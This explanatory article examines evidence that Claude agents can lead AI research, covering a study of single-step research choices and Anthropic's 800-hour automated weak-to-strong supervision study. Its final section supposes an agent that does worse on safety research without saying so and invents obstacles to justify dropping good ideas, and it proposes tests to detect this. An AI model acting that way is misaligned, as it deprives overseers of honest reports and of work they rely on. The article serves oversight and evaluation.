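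The moments came from coding sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64%.

With 129 moments, the 95% confidence intervals are about 42% to 59% for Opus 4.5 and 55% to 72% for Mythos Preview. They overlap slightly, so the study is fairly good evidence of improvement but does not measure it precisely.

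Because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, even a model with no better judgment than theirs could win most of the comparisons. Suppose two equally good researchers each make a sensible choice 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the first chooses badly, the second will still choose sensibly 80% of the time, so comparing them only at those moments would make the second look far better. A model that won 64% of such comparisons could therefore have worse judgment than the researchers.

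In practice, researchers' mistakes are related because some moments would mislead almost anyone, so a second researcher might have won far fewer than 80% of the comparisons. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like test and uses the researchers' choices as a fixed yardstick for comparing models. A fairer test would draw moments at random or show the same 129 moments to other researchers. The copy of Claude that compared the suggestions should also be unable to identify which one came from the person, because it has already been shown that the person's choice led to a detour.

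The study covers single steps. A system that leads research has to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices, including a mistake it made 20 steps ago and has built on since.

### Running a whole search

Anthropic's 800-hour study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one involved a much longer chain of decisions. Claude agents, which the company calls Automated Alignment Researchers, carried out the study. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

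Anthropic measured success against two reference points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor performed by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model performed after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that produced a strong model with 70% accuracy would recover half the gap.

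The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and used the results to decide what to try next. They recovered 97% of the gap, whereas two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. In the example, recovering 23% of the gap gives 64.6% accuracy, and recovering 97% gives 79.4%.

The agents worked for about 800 hours, while two people working full-time for a week put in only about 80. The agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford to give them that much time. The comparison shows what each approach achieved at a practical cost, but not that an agent gets more done in an hour than a researcher does.

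According to Anthropic, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric but did nothing else important. That satisfies most of the control test, because an AutoResearch L3 system is allowed to work towards a goal that people set.

The rubric also replaced much of the supervision a human would otherwise provide. Every method received a score, so the agents could drop weak branches without asking anyone whether the results looked promising. Most research problems have no such score. To create one, somebody has to decide in advance what a good answer would look like, and that can be the hardest part of the research.

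The agents found methods that worked very well in the setting where they were scored, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind that Anthropic needs to supervise. Showing that the methods solved the original problem would require separate evidence.

The project is among the best candidates for AI-led research inside any company, if the claim is only that agents can lead a search for a high score on a well-designed problem. The 97% does not mean that the agents had nearly solved the supervision of stronger models. To prevent that misreading without human help, the agents would have had to question their own metric, test their methods on larger models and report the disappointing result.

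### Rejecting a branch for a hidden reason

When a system that leads research drops a line of work, it also has to do so for scientific reasons and report those reasons truthfully. An agent that does worse work on one kind of research without saying so could abandon solutions that work and invent obstacles to explain why.

A laboratory could test whether an agent's performance depends on how its work is described by giving it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. For example, the agent might complete 30 of 100 tasks when the instructions describe them as research on making models faster, but only 20 of 100 when the instructions describe them as safety research.

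The agent would then complete a third fewer tasks because of how someone described the work. A project that relied on the agent to choose branches could reject a good idea and record a false reason for rejecting it. Checking the finished results would not recover the idea, because it would not be among them. To find such cases, a laboratory would have to reopen a sample of rejected branches and check whether the reported obstacles were real.

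An agent that openly declined the work would be easier to accommodate, because a person could then overrule the refusal or use a different model. AutoResearch L3 allows people to handle such exceptions.

Evidence that an agent rejects branches honestly may also go out of date when a company changes models. The company might spend months testing one model, then switch to a more capable one that behaves differently. It would need to repeat at least some of the tests with each new model, in the subjects where it planned to use that model.
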